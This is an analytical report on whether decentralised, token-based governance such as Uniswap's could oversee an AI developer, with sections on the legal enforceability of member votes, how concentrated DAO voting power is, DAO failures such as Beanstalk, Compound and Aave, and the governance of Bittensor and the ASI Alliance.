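At Anthropic, a handful of trustees choose most of the board. Decentralised governance would give that power, or more, to thousands of members, users or token holders. They could make the board's decisions themselves, elect the directors, or veto some of the directors' decisions. Software can count their votes and pay out money it holds, but it cannot dismiss a chief executive or delete a model from a private server. For those decisions, voters would need rights that a court would enforce.

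### From tokens to a result

Uniswap is software for trading digital tokens on the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its governance token, UNI, vote on changes to the software and on how to spend its treasury. An AI developer could copy most of this voting procedure.

Before anyone can vote, somebody has to create the tokens and decide who gets them. The founders of Lido, a service that pools customers' Ethereum currency to earn fees, created a billion tokens in 2020. They put 36% in a treasury and gave the rest to themselves and early investors, according to the complaint summarised in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The first allocation may later be diluted. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs and found that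 30 had no cap on the total number of tokens, and that 19 of those had no limit on how fast the number could grow. A majority at such a DAO could vote to issue new tokens to its allies, a danger that OpenAI's Class N shares were designed to avoid.

UNI holders cannot vote until they delegate their tokens, to themselves or to somebody else. According to Uniswap's *Glossary*, delegating does not lock or move the tokens, and holders can change delegates at any time. In the systems studied in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023), a delegate cannot pass the votes on to another delegate. The paper also found that having to delegate confuses people. At ENS, a DAO that manages names for blockchain accounts, almost 30% of the votes on an average day came from accounts with no voting power. Feichtinger and colleagues suspect that many of these voters did not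 realise they had to delegate to themselves first.

A delegate with at least 1 million UNI can submit a proposal. The threshold used to be 2.5 million, and Umar and O'Donnell proposed the lower figure so that more delegates could take part. Each proposal contains finished code that runs as written if the vote succeeds.

Voting on a Uniswap proposal opens after a two-day delay and lasts seven days. A proposal passes if it has more votes for than against and at least 40 million in favour. Only votes in favour count towards this quorum, so a proposal with 39 million votes for and none against fails, while one with 41 million for and 40 million against passes. A successful proposal then waits two days in a timelock, after which anyone can trigger the code.

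A quorum can also block proposals to lower it. Uniswap's first vote was on a proposal to lower the quorum and the threshold for submitting proposals, and it failed because too few people voted for it, according to Other Internet's *Tracking the Rise of Interest Representation in Uniswap Governance*.

### Dismissing a chief executive in 23 days

Suppose an AI developer adopted the rules in Uniswap's *Governance Process*, as updated in April 2026, and a member proposed dismissing the chief executive.

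| Stage | Minimum days | What the motion needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discussion on a public forum | 7 | General agreement, without a count |
| Poll outside the blockchain | 5 | 10 million votes in favour, and more for than against |
| Delay before voting | 2 | A delegate with 1 million votes to submit it |
| Binding vote | 7 | 40 million votes in favour, and more for than against |
| Timelock | 2 | Nothing further |
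| Total | 23 | |

If a member had posted such a motion on 17 November 2023, the day OpenAI's board announced Sam Altman's dismissal, Altman would have known about it that day and kept his job until at least 10 December.

The voting software enforces only the last three stages. The first two, the forum and the poll, are community guidelines, so a delegate with a million votes could probably skip them and finish in 11 days. But voters who value the guidelines might reject the motion for that reason.

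The number of tokens needed to carry the motion depends on how many opponents vote. The minimum of 40 million is 4% of the billion UNI issued. Pahari and colleagues calculated that in September 2025 about 63% of all UNI was outside the treasury, and that holders had registered 19% of the total to vote by delegating it. On those figures, 40 million is about 6% of the tokens outside the treasury and 21% of those registered. If every registered token voted, the motion would need just over 96 million. A minority could therefore dismiss the chief executive if most holders didn't vote, but a well-supported chief executive could defeat the motion by getting supporters to vote.

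Other protocols make it easier for a minority to stop a motion. Under the *Governance Parameters* of Cosmos, a separate blockchain network, voting lasts 14 days, the quorum is 40% and 33.4% of the participating voting power can veto a proposal. A motion to dismiss a chief executive would fail if 34% vetoed it, even if 60% voted for it. Starting a motion is easier, because anybody can contribute to the required deposit of 250 of the network's tokens.

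### Where a few people keep discretion

DAOs cannot wait 11 days to pay staff or repair a fault that thieves are exploiting, so many leave some decisions to small groups. A multisig might let any three of five named people spend from an account. An emergency council, often acting through a multisig, can pause the software or install an urgent repair without a full vote. A foundation can employ people and sign contracts on the DAO's behalf.

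Blockworks' *Lido Token Transparency Filing* states that no single person or entity can control the DAO, but it also lists an executive director, a chief operating officer and a chief of staking at Lido's two foundations. Token holders may still make the final decisions while the executives know the business and draft most of the proposals put to a vote, much as managers do in Fama and Jensen's account of ordinary companies. For some decisions, Lido uses an "optimistic" procedure, in which a motion passes unless enough token holders object.

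People who control the voting software may be able to decide who votes, which is a much greater power. Justin Sun, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, is suing World Liberty Financial, a company linked to Donald Trump. He alleges that it froze his tokens and removed his voting rights, and that an anonymous "guardian" account and a three-of-five multisig form a separate control structure. He called this "a dictatorship wearing the mask of a DAO", according to CryptoPotato's *Justin Sun Scores Court Win Against World Liberty Financial*. The company rejects his accusations and has sued him for defamation, and no court has ruled on the dispute. But an independent researcher had found a blacklist function in a later version of the token's code. Before relying on a token vote at an AI developer, members would need to know who could change the voting software.

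An AI developer would probably need an emergency council too, to halt a dangerous model on the day someone discovered its faults. A five-member council with that power would resemble OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, except that the voters could choose and remove its members.

### Counting tokens, people or credits

Decentralised voting usually gives one vote per token, so anyone can buy influence without proving who they are. At an AI developer that used this rule, a rich investor who bought enough tokens would have more say over a model's safety than a thousand ordinary users.

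Giving each person one vote avoids that, but the organisers must then check that each account belongs to a different person. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) examines one DAO with this rule, Proof of Humanity, which is built around a register of verified people. An AI developer could easily identify its employees from the payroll. Customers would be harder to identify, because one person may have several accounts and one company account may serve thousands of staff. A vote open to everyone would need something like passport or biometric checks, and many people would reasonably hesitate to give that information to an AI company.

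Quadratic voting is designed to measure how strongly people feel. Each voter receives a budget of credits to spread over many decisions, and casting *n* votes on one decision uses *n*² credits. The first vote uses one credit, the second three more and the third five more, so voters have a reason to save their credits for the decisions that matter most to them.

Suppose 60 users mildly favour releasing a tool that imitates voices, and each buys one vote. Ten others oppose it because they have seen relatives lose money to fraud, and each spends 49 credits to buy seven votes. The ten win by 70 votes to 60, although they would have lost by 60 to 10 if each person had one vote.

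This result fails if voters can create false identities. A voter with 100 credits can buy 10 votes, but by splitting the credits equally among 100 false identities, the same voter can buy one vote with each credit, or 100 in total. In general, *c* credits divided equally among *k* identities buy *k* × √(*c*/*k*) votes, or √(*kc*), so the total grows with the square root of the number of identities.

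| Voting rule | Votes with one identity | Votes with 100 identities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One token, one vote (100 tokens) | 100 | 100 |
| One person, one vote | 1 | 100 |
| Quadratic voting (100 credits in total) | 10 | 100 |

If the organisers give every new account its own 100 credits, 100 fake accounts can buy 1,000 votes. When each token carries one vote, splitting tokens among many accounts gains nothing, so anonymous communities have a good practical reason to count tokens even though this favours the rich.

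### What code can and cannot enforce

Code enforces voters' decisions best when what they govern is on the blockchain. OpenZeppelin, which publishes widely used voting software, explains that when the timelock carries out proposals, it must also hold the assets voters govern. If an AI developer kept $500 million of digital currency in the timelock, the chief executive could not spend any of it without a successful vote. Voters could also control another contract's settings, or a permission recorded on the blockchain, such as the right to issue more tokens.

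Employment is harder to control through a blockchain. The company employs the chief executive, and its bank and staff take instructions from people the board has authorised. If token holders voted to dismiss the chief executive and the board ignored the vote, the chief executive could stay in the job.

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are files on private servers. A blockchain cannot detect whether somebody has copied or deleted them. The developer could program its servers to check for a successful vote before loading a new model, but engineers with enough access could remove the check. Encrypting the weights and splitting the key among several people would be safer, because no engineer could unlock them alone. But once the key holders had unlocked a model for customers to use, a later vote could not force the server's operators to erase their copy.

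Computing contracts and data centres also depend on people. A developer's suppliers would expect payment whatever its token holders decided, and a data centre keeps running until somebody with access shuts it down. Sharma and colleagues noted that DAOs hire people for work that software cannot do.

Control of a treasury would still give voters indirect power. If the developer relied on a monthly payment from it, voters could withhold the money until management withdrew a model. This would work on a small laboratory with no other income, but a company with billions of dollars in sales could ignore the threat.

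### Making a vote legally binding

Delaware law offers several ways to give voters an enforceable right. The most direct is to write it into the charter, since directors run a company except where its charter provides otherwise. A charter could require a members' vote before anybody dismissed the chief executive. The directors could not remove that requirement alone, because amending a charter normally also takes the stockholders' approval. But a charter that transfers the board's powers to other people also transfers the duties that go with them, and it is hard to see how a court would hold 50,000 anonymous voters to a duty of care.

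A special-class share would fit existing practice better. OpenAI's Class N shares already let a nonprofit choose directors, and Anthropic's Class T shares let a trust do the same. An AI developer could issue a similar share with the right to elect directors or block certain decisions, and give it to an organisation that must vote as its members direct.

Anthropic's seven founders could give users a say without amending the charter by signing a stockholder agreement to cast their 50.1% of the general vote according to the result of a user poll. Since 2024, the Delaware Code has also expressly allowed a company to promise its stockholders that it will not take certain actions without someone's consent. Both kinds of contract are easier to undo than a charter, because the parties can usually agree to end them, and users who had not signed might have no right to object.

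A computer program cannot own a share or go to court, so the voters need a legal organisation to act for them. Wyoming designed one for DAOs. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) lets at least 100 people with a common nonprofit purpose form an association that is legally separate from its members. The association can hold property, sue in its own name and earn profits, but it generally cannot distribute those profits. Its members can vote through software, and they select or dismiss the administrators who act for it by a majority of the votes cast, unless its rules provide otherwise. Amendments in the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), effective 1 July 2026, mostly make minor changes to the wording, but they also make clear that an administrator need not be a member.

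The 2024 Act does not mention company shares, but it lets an association hold personal property, which normally includes them. A vote to replace a director of a Delaware AI developer might then work like this:

1. The association's members pass a motion to remove the director, which takes at least 11 days under Uniswap's binding rules.
2. An administrator signs a written consent on behalf of the association, as holder of the special share.
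3. The company records the change and stops treating that person as a director.

The software cannot enforce any of this after the votes are counted. If the administrator refused to sign, the members would have to vote again to appoint another. If the company refused to accept the signature, the association would have to sue, as Eldon Klaassen's opponents and supporters did when they disagreed about who ran Allegro.

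Members of a Wyoming association do not owe it a fiduciary duty merely because they are members, unless its rules impose one. They must act in good faith, but a member may vote mainly for personal gain, which a director may not do. By default, members can sell their votes freely, and the association does not have to keep a list of members. A rival AI developer might therefore buy enough votes to influence a release without anyone knowing, so the association would need rules requiring members with many votes to identify themselves.

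### Who pays when a DAO breaks the law

Voters in a DAO that has not formed a legal organisation risk becoming liable for what it does. The first major American case concerned Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) considered illegal. In June 2023 a federal judge ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website, according to the CFTC (2023). He held that the DAO was a "person" under the relevant statute and could therefore violate it. In an earlier order, the CFTC had found the founders liable, partly because they were members of the DAO.

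Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO, so the judge heard only one side. This makes the ruling a weaker guide to what another court would decide. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the investment firm Grayscale, suggested in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* that anyone who appeared would have identified themselves as a member and might have had to pay for the DAO's conduct.

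Lido DAO did not answer the lawsuit against it either, but four investment firms that were sued with it did. The plaintiff, Andrew Samuels, had bought about 132 Lido tokens in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He claimed that the tokens were securities that Lido should have registered. Dolphin, an entity that was not a defendant, argued that Lido was only software and could not be sued. Judge Vince Chhabria questioned whether Dolphin was entitled to speak for Lido. Its argument did not convince him, because the complaint described an organisation that held a treasury, made decisions by vote and had hired more than 70 employees.

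In November 2024 the judge allowed Samuels to argue that Lido was a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. Three of the four firms Samuels sued, including the investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), could be partners because they had allegedly taken part in Lido's governance or planned to. The judge dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged little more than that it bought tokens. He did not decide whether everyone who had voted was a partner.

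At that stage the judge had to assume that Samuels's allegations were true. A lawyer told DL News that the decision only let the case continue and set no precedent. Even so, the reasoning would worry a careful voter, because the only firm to escape the case was the one that had stayed out of governance. That gives members a reason not to vote, which is a problem for a DAO that needs a quorum.

Claims against an AI developer could be far larger than a token buyer's losses. If a model helped somebody attack a hospital network, the victims might sue any voter who had approved its release and had money to pay. A Wyoming association reduces this risk because its members are not liable merely for being members. Owning the developer through a corporation also reduces it, since stockholders ordinarily lose no more than they invested. Neither structure protects people from liability for their own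 wrongdoing.

### Replacing the board, electing it or vetoing it

Under decentralised voting, what the directors could still do alone would depend on which decisions the voters take over. Supporters of decentralised governance often propose "a vote" without specifying what would be left to the directors.

| Role of the voters | What the directors lose | What the directors can still do alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
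| Replace the board | The power to decide | Nothing, on matters reserved for the voters |
| Elect the board | Control over who sits on it | Dismiss the chief executive or allow a release, then face removal |
| Veto the board | The power to complete certain decisions | Refuse to act, and decide anything outside the veto |

If voters replace the board, four directors can no longer suddenly dismiss a chief executive. But holders of 51% of the votes can do so in three weeks without any other body's consent, so one body still decides alone. This arrangement also brings voters closest to running the business themselves, which was the basis of the partnership claim against Lido's investors.

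Elected directors could act as quickly as appointed ones. If OpenAI's board had been elected, it could still have dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Voters who wanted him back would have needed at least 11 days to replace the directors, more than twice as long as staff and Microsoft took. However, the directors might have been more careful if they had expected to defend their decision to voters.

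If voters held a veto, the directors would need the voters' consent as well as a majority on the board, so neither group could act alone. The voters could block a dismissal or a release but could not initiate one. They also could not withdraw a model already on sale if the directors ignored evidence that it was dangerous.

A veto also needs a rule for people who do not vote. Suppose a developer applied Uniswap's quorum of 40 million votes to each release. If the directors needed the voters' approval, a release with 39 million votes in favour and none against would fail. If the release went ahead unless 40 million votes opposed it, 39 million votes against would not stop it.

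## Do decentralised organisations keep power out of a few hands?

In most large decentralised organisations, power is still in a few hands. Pahari and colleagues examined blockchain records from September 2025 and found that the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of 48 DAOs. That is less concentrated than at Meta or SpaceX, where one founder can outvote everyone else. But a small group can often decide a vote that is open to thousands of people, and some rules that DAOs adopted to protect their votes have made that group smaller.

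### Measuring concentration

Researchers usually measure concentration with two numbers. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of holders who together have more than half the votes. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income and wealth, runs from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to 1, when a single holder has everything.

Suppose five members hold 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 tokens. The two largest holders have 70 of the 100 tokens, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 2. The differences between each pair of holdings add up to 180. Dividing that by the number of members times the number of tokens, 5 × 100, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.36.

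If 95 more people join with a tiny fraction of a token each, the same two members can still decide every vote, but the Gini coefficient rises to about 0.97. A very high Gini coefficient may therefore mean only that a DAO has attracted many small holders. Feichtinger and colleagues found values above 0.9 among token holders in 20 of the 21 DAOs they studied, compared with 0.7 to 0.85 for wealth in most countries. The Nakamoto coefficient is a better guide to whether a few people can decide alone.

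Both measures count blockchain addresses, not people. A DAO therefore looks less concentrated than it is when one person splits tokens across ten addresses, and more concentrated when an exchange keeps thousands of customers' tokens at one address.

### Rules that protect votes and concentrate them

Pahari and colleagues put part of the blame on the rules for registering, locking and delegating tokens. Three quarters of the 48 DAOs they studied require holders to register tokens before voting, which helps exclude treasury tokens and tokens that staff have not yet earned. But at those DAOs, holders had registered only 21% of eligible tokens on average. Many of the rest were held on exchanges or in lending software that offers no way to register. At 14 DAOs, more tokens were held this way than were registered to vote.

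In 2022 Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap. After an outcry it withdrew and called the registration a mistake. Lido does not require registration, and according to Pahari and colleagues, Binance holds enough Lido tokens to guarantee the result of a vote there. An exchange could therefore decide a vote alone, using tokens it holds for its customers.

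Other DAOs make holders lock up, or stake, their tokens before voting, so that nobody can buy votes, use them and sell them the next day. At Aave, a lending service that runs as a DAO, one person bought a large number of tokens just for the duration of two votes. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs in which 10 attackers had bought votes on the open market. They found no such attack on a DAO that required staking.

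Curve, a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) that runs an exchange, gives full voting power only to holders who lock their tokens for four years, a rule meant to stop people buying votes. Holders cannot sell locked tokens, so many prefer to hand theirs to an intermediary called Convex, which locks them, passes on most of the profits and keeps the votes. Convex had 53% of the voting power at Curve, enough to win any simple majority vote alone, and 46% at another DAO, Frax. Two other intermediaries had majorities at the DAOs Angle and Balancer.

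Delegation has had a weaker effect. In a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates held a share of the vote over five percentage points larger than the ten largest holders would have had by voting directly. The gap reached 19.5 points at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, but it was negligible in about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation. Most DAOs make each holder choose a single delegate, but 0x lets holders divide their votes among several, and delegation there made voting power less concentrated.

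Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, suspect that websites for choosing delegates concentrate power further by letting token holders sort the list by voting power, which draws more votes to the delegates at the top. They counted how many delegates it took to form a majority in June 2025. Feichtinger and colleagues made a similar count in January 2023 and found that fewer than ten delegates were enough in 17 of the 21 DAOs they studied.

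| DAO | Delegates needed for a majority, January 2023 | Delegates needed, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniswap | 11 | 16 |
| Compound | 6 | 13 |
| ENS | 19 | 1 |

Voting power appears to have spread out at Uniswap and Compound, but the comparison is rough because the earlier study left out exchanges and accounts run by software. Pahari and colleagues found that ENS had allowed tokens from its own treasury to register, so the single delegate at ENS may not be a person, and many of that delegate's votes may come from the DAO itself.

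### If 8% vote, just over 4% decide

Low turnout further shrinks the group that can decide a vote. If a DAO has 100 million tokens and holders vote with 8 million of them, 4,000,001 are enough to win. That is just over 4% of the total, so a proposal can pass even if the holders of nearly 96% of the tokens oppose it, because most of them didn't vote.

Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Governance*, collected 449 votes held at four large decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) up to December 2022. In almost every vote, the three or four largest voters together could have decided the result.

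| DAO | Average number of voters | Tokens cast, as a share of all tokens | Half of the tokens cast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compound | 72 | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Lido | 6.5 | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Uniswap | 773 | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Aave | 122 | 3.2% | 1.6% |

At Uniswap, 2.3% could not carry a motion because the quorum is 4%, although slightly more than 2.3% could defeat one at average turnout.

People may also stop voting because there is too much to vote on. Tchuente (2026), in *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance*, followed 136 DAOs quarter by quarter from 2020 to 2022. The typical DAO voted on seven proposals a quarter, and its three most powerful voters cast 89% of the votes. Participation kept pace with the number of proposals only up to about nine a quarter. Below that level, 10% more proposals went with roughly 11% more active voters, and above it with only about 6% more.

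Tchuente does not claim that the workload caused this. A dispute could both produce a burst of proposals and drive people away. But reading proposals takes time, and someone holding a few dollars' worth of tokens has little reason to do it.

### Who writes the question

DAOs let members both propose and approve decisions, but whoever writes a proposal still tends to win. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) covers 127,281 proposals from 2020 to 2023 on Snapshot, the website where most DAOs vote outside the blockchain. The option the proposal's author voted for received a vote share 58.8 percentage points higher than otherwise similar options.

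Some of this advantage came from the proposal's author voting with their own tokens. In proposals where both the author and others voted, removing the author's tokens cut the advantage from 45.6 points to 29.7. The advantage was also smaller in the largest financial DAOs, at 27 to 33 points.

The remaining advantage may be innocent, because proposal authors drop ideas that do badly in forum discussions, so most proposals that reach a vote are already popular. But busy voters may also just follow the author's choice or the running total, both of which Snapshot normally shows while voting is open. Balietti and colleagues could not separate these causes.

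Insiders rarely have enough votes to win alone. In *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (2023) found that owners, administrators and developers of DAO projects cast about 4% of the votes in the median DAO of the 872 studied. Counting those who worked on other DAOs' projects, they held a majority on average in at least 66 DAOs (7.54%). In 178 DAOs (20.41%), the DAO's own insiders had decided at least one proposal by themselves. Insiders who usually get their way must therefore do so largely by persuading others or by choosing what comes to a vote.

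Kitzler and colleagues also checked who owned the tokens in the days before 8,116 votes. In 1,202 of them (14.81%), enough tokens changed hands to shift the majority, and these shifts became much more frequent just before voting. This suggests that people were acquiring tokens in order to vote, though the records cannot show why any particular person did so.

### Votes that nobody can sell

If tradable votes are the problem, DAOs whose members cannot sell their votes should spread power more evenly. Sharma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Future of Algorithmic Organization*, tested this on 100 DAOs chosen from 2,391 to represent different purposes, sizes and ways of voting. DAOs with tradable tokens had clearly higher Gini coefficients than those without. DAOs for research, sport or other social purposes were less concentrated than those for investment or infrastructure, and most financial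 DAOs became more concentrated over time.

This evidence is weaker than it first seems. The Nakamoto coefficient showed no consistent difference between DAOs with and without tradable tokens. A tradable token can raise the Gini coefficient just by attracting many small buyers, as in the example of the 95 newcomers. Only about 15 of the 100 DAOs had tokens without a market value.

Voting power became less concentrated at CityDAO, which uses quadratic voting, and the researchers thought the voting rule might have helped. In their earlier study of ten DAOs, Sharma and colleagues found that it also became less concentrated at Proof of Humanity, where each verified person has one vote. It became more concentrated over time at Compound, BitDAO and BanklessDAO, where votes depend on tokens held. These one or two successes show that concentration isn't inevitable, but they don't prove that counting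 people instead of tokens works everywhere.

### Four failures

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, let people vote with deposits as soon as they made them. An emergency rule also let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal after one day, before the normal voting period ended. In April 2022 somebody submitted a proposal to send the project's funds to an account they controlled, and waited a day. They then took out a flash loan of about $1 billion, which, as Falk and colleagues explain, required no security because the borrower must repay such a loan within the same transaction. In that transaction, they used the money to acquire more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan.

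Many people whose money was at stake had no chance to object. If Beanstalk had counted only deposits made before the proposal appeared, the loan would have been useless. A timelock after the vote would also have given honest members time to respond.

At Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, having many voters did not stop a foundation from spending the DAO's tokens before voters had approved it. In March 2023 the new DAO's first proposal included giving the Arbitrum Foundation tokens that, according to Kitzler and colleagues, were worth $1 billion. During the vote it emerged that the foundation had already begun using some of them, and it described the vote as ratifying decisions it had already made. Holders rejected the proposal by a large majority. The foundation then offered new terms, including a gradual release of the remaining tokens, but the vote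 could not undo what it had already spent.

At Compound, a minority of token holders won under the ordinary rules. In July 2024 a group led by a trader known as Humpy asked the DAO to put 499,000 of its tokens, then worth about $24 million, into an investment product the group controlled. Earlier attempts had failed, but Proposal 289 passed at the end of a weekend by about 682,000 votes to 634,000. The winning side had 6.8% of Compound's 10 million tokens. Low turnout was not the whole explanation, because turnout was well above the average that Falk and colleagues had found. But opponents with another 0.5% of the tokens could have changed the result.

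Critics called this an attack on the DAO. The group could reply that it had held tokens, made a public proposal and won the vote. Within days it agreed to drop the plan in return for work on a way to pay token holders a share of Compound's income. Unlike Beanstalk's members, both sides had time to bargain, because the timelock delayed the transfer of the money.

Aave shows how little a DAO may control even when nobody borrows votes or breaks a rule. Its members govern the lending software, but a private company, Aave Labs, runs the main website. In December 2025 the company announced a partnership with the trading service CoW Swap. A week later, according to ForkLog, a delegate claimed that fees from the website's trades were now going to an account that Aave Labs controlled. DL News reported that this revenue had previously gone to the DAO, and *Aave's Winter of Discontent*, published by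 Rekt News, put it at $10 million a year.

Aave Labs answered that the DAO owned the programs on the blockchain while the company owned the website and paid to run it, according to The Cryptonomist (2025). A critic in the DAO's forum thread, *[ARFC] $AAVE token alignment. Phase 1*, objected that the company was making money from a product the DAO had funded.

On 16 December Ernesto Boado, Aave Labs' former chief technology officer, proposed that the DAO own the web address, social media accounts and brand. Five days later Aave Labs put his proposal to a vote without consulting him. In The Block's *'A hostile takeover attempt'*, the company said no rule required an author's permission and that some critics "don't have the votes to be successful".

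The critics lost the vote, with 55.29% against the proposal, 41.21% abstaining and 3.5% in favour, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *Aave DAO Rejects Brand Ownership Proposal After Governance Vote* (2025). Some who abstained may have objected more to the rushed procedure than to the idea. Particle News' *aave dao rejects brand asset transfer in record turnout* put turnout at about 1.8 million tokens, or 11% of the total. It also reported that the company's founder, Stani Kulechov, had recently bought $10–15 million of tokens but denied voting with them.

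Even a unanimous vote might not have forced the transfer. According to DL News, Boado's plan was for the DAO to request it, so the members would have been asking Aave Labs to give up property it already held.

### The case for DAOs

Defenders of DAOs can point out that critics know all this because DAO votes are public. Outsiders can see how each address voted at Uniswap and how many tokens it used, but they cannot learn when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee delayed a model, or why. Members can use public voting records too. Pahari and colleagues describe how someone at Indexed Finance noticed a malicious proposal and warned the other members, who voted it down at the last minute.

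Large holders also sometimes lose. The investment firm a16z voted against making Uniswap's software available on another blockchain, BNB. Falk and colleagues report that other voters overruled it, including several delegates to whom a16z had given votes. A holder who dislikes how a delegate votes can switch delegates without waiting for an annual meeting. But Messias and Ide conclude that delegates often have different priorities from the people they represent, so holders may not switch much.

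Buying a majority outright is usually expensive. Falk and colleagues estimated that changing the result of most votes in their sample would have required tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But Beanstalk's attacker needed the money for only one transaction. The votes that passed Compound's Proposal 289 were worth about $33 million at July 2024 prices, and their owners still had the tokens afterwards.

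The most distinctive protection is that members can leave with a copy of the software and set up a rival version, which gives the majority a reason to compromise. After a thief drained the first well-known DAO in 2016, Ethereum's users disagreed about whether to reverse the theft. Most moved to a version of the blockchain that reversed it, while others kept the original, now called Ethereum Classic.

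Members of an AI developer could do the same only if the company published its models' weights and they had the computers to run them. Selling their tokens would protect them from a fall in price, but not from a dangerous model. The threat of leaving would work best for staff, and OpenAI's employees made that threat in 2023 without needing votes.

### Applying the evidence to an AI developer

The Aave dispute is the closest parallel, though Aave's members at least controlled the lending software. An AI developer would normally own the weights and hold the computing contracts itself, so its managers could respond to an unwelcome vote much as Aave Labs did. A special class of share with the right to elect directors would put voters in a stronger position than Aave's members, because a court could enforce that right.

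Whoever wrote the proposals would probably have an even greater advantage at an AI developer than at a DAO. Anyone with the skill can read the code that a Uniswap proposal would run, whereas management would have the results of a model's safety tests and most voters would depend on its summary. Balietti and colleagues treat showing voters the proposal author's vote and the running total as a design choice. An AI developer could hide both until voting closed and print the opponents' case beside management's.

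Turnout at an AI developer might not be as low as in DAOs. DAO votes often concern fees, interest rates and grants, which many small holders can safely ignore. Staff might pay more attention to a vote on who runs the company, given that over nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the letter. Ordinary users would probably vote less often, especially if the developer asked them to approve every model update. Even one update a week would mean 13 votes a quarter, and in Tchuente's study participation lagged above about nine. Fatigue would be much less of a problem if users only elected directors once a year.

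Flash loans and last-minute purchases matter only where votes can be transferred. An AI developer could block both by giving employees or verified members non-transferable votes. If it used tradable tokens, ten large holders might end up in control, as in most of the 48 DAOs. The public could then be worse off than with a board of ten, because directors are publicly known, have fiduciary duties and cannot sell their seats to a rival overnight.

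## What happened when AI projects and technology companies let people vote?

No leading AI developer is known to have let users, token holders or the public decide who runs it or which models it releases. The closest examples are two AI projects built on blockchains, three votes that Facebook held on its own policies, and several consultations about how chatbots should behave. In most of them, the organisers could still act without the voters' approval, and Facebook eventually abolished voting.

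### Bittensor's three keys

Bittensor is a network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for AI work. It consists of subnets, each with an owner and a task that contributors compete to do best. Its backers present it as an alternative to AI built by a handful of corporations, according to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*.

TAO holders help decide where Bittensor's money goes, but they cannot vote on the network's rules. The network constantly issues new TAO, and holders can steer more of it to a subnet by staking their tokens there. Bittensor's documentation page *Governance* says that software upgrades go through a multisig called the Triumvirate, whose three keys belong to the Opentensor Foundation. Any two keyholders can upgrade the network without anyone else voting. Blockworks reports that the keyholders are employees of the foundation, which has not disclosed their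 names.

Bittensor once had a Senate, where the holders with the largest stakes voted, but developers have removed it from the software. Co-founder Jacob Steeves led the Opentensor Foundation until February 2026. He is now a core developer at a separate body, the Rao Foundation, which writes the main software and runs the computers that add new blocks to the blockchain. The Rao Foundation could perhaps obstruct an upgrade by switching those computers off, but it has no formal vote on upgrades.

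In 2026 Covenant AI, one of Bittensor's most prominent developers, left the network and accused Steeves of exercising far more control than the public believed. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the arrangement "decentralisation theatre". According to BTC-Echo's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, Covenant said it had lost its subnets' token income and its moderation rights, and that conspicuous token sales had put it under financial pressure. TAO fell by about 18%. BTC-Echo cautioned that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. Whether or not Steeves did these things, two keyholders could change the rules that determined Covenant's income, and Covenant had no vote to stop them.

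Covenant had trained a 72-billion-parameter language model on Bittensor, using participants' computers across the internet and letting anyone join without approval. The computing was widely spread, but control of the network was not. Vitalik Buterin drew this distinction between a system's machines and the people who control them.

Bittensor plans to add a check on the Triumvirate. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), which the project had not put into operation by August, a change would go through three steps:

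1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits it.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to consider it, and two of the three members must approve.
3. Up to 32 reviewers, drawn from leading subnet owners and large stakers, have between one and two days to cancel it. The change takes effect unless at least 51% object.

If the reviewers fill all 32 seats and the 51% refers to seats, 17 people must object within two days to block a proposal, and anyone who doesn't respond in time in effect votes yes. The reviewers cannot make proposals. Replacing a member of the Triumvirate would go through the same steps, so it would need the approval of two of the three members. The plan would be an improvement because it would give some large participants a veto, but ordinary TAO holders would influence decisions only indirectly, through where they stake. Steeves has published a roadmap that aims for full decentralisation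 by around December 2027.

### The merger that one member never put to a vote

The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance held votes on a major decision. In March 2024 three blockchain projects, Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol, proposed replacing their separate tokens with a single one. They expected the combined tokens to be worth about $7.5 billion. Fetch.ai runs a platform for AI agents, SingularityNET a marketplace for AI services, and Ocean Protocol an exchange for data.

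Mayer Brown's *Three-Body Problem* (2024), a law firm's analysis, describes the different ways the three projects approved the merger. SingularityNET needed a supermajority of its token holders. Fetch.ai held three votes, with results reported in Valopers' *ASI-01*, *ASI-02* and *ASI-03* (all 2024). Ocean joined without asking its token holders.

| Fetch.ai's question, April 2024 | Turnout (quorum 40%) | In favour |
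| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn Fetch.ai's token, FET, into the new one | 44.81% | 99.81% |
| Merge SingularityNET's token | 43.79% | 99.55% |
| Merge Ocean's token | 43.74% | 99.75% |

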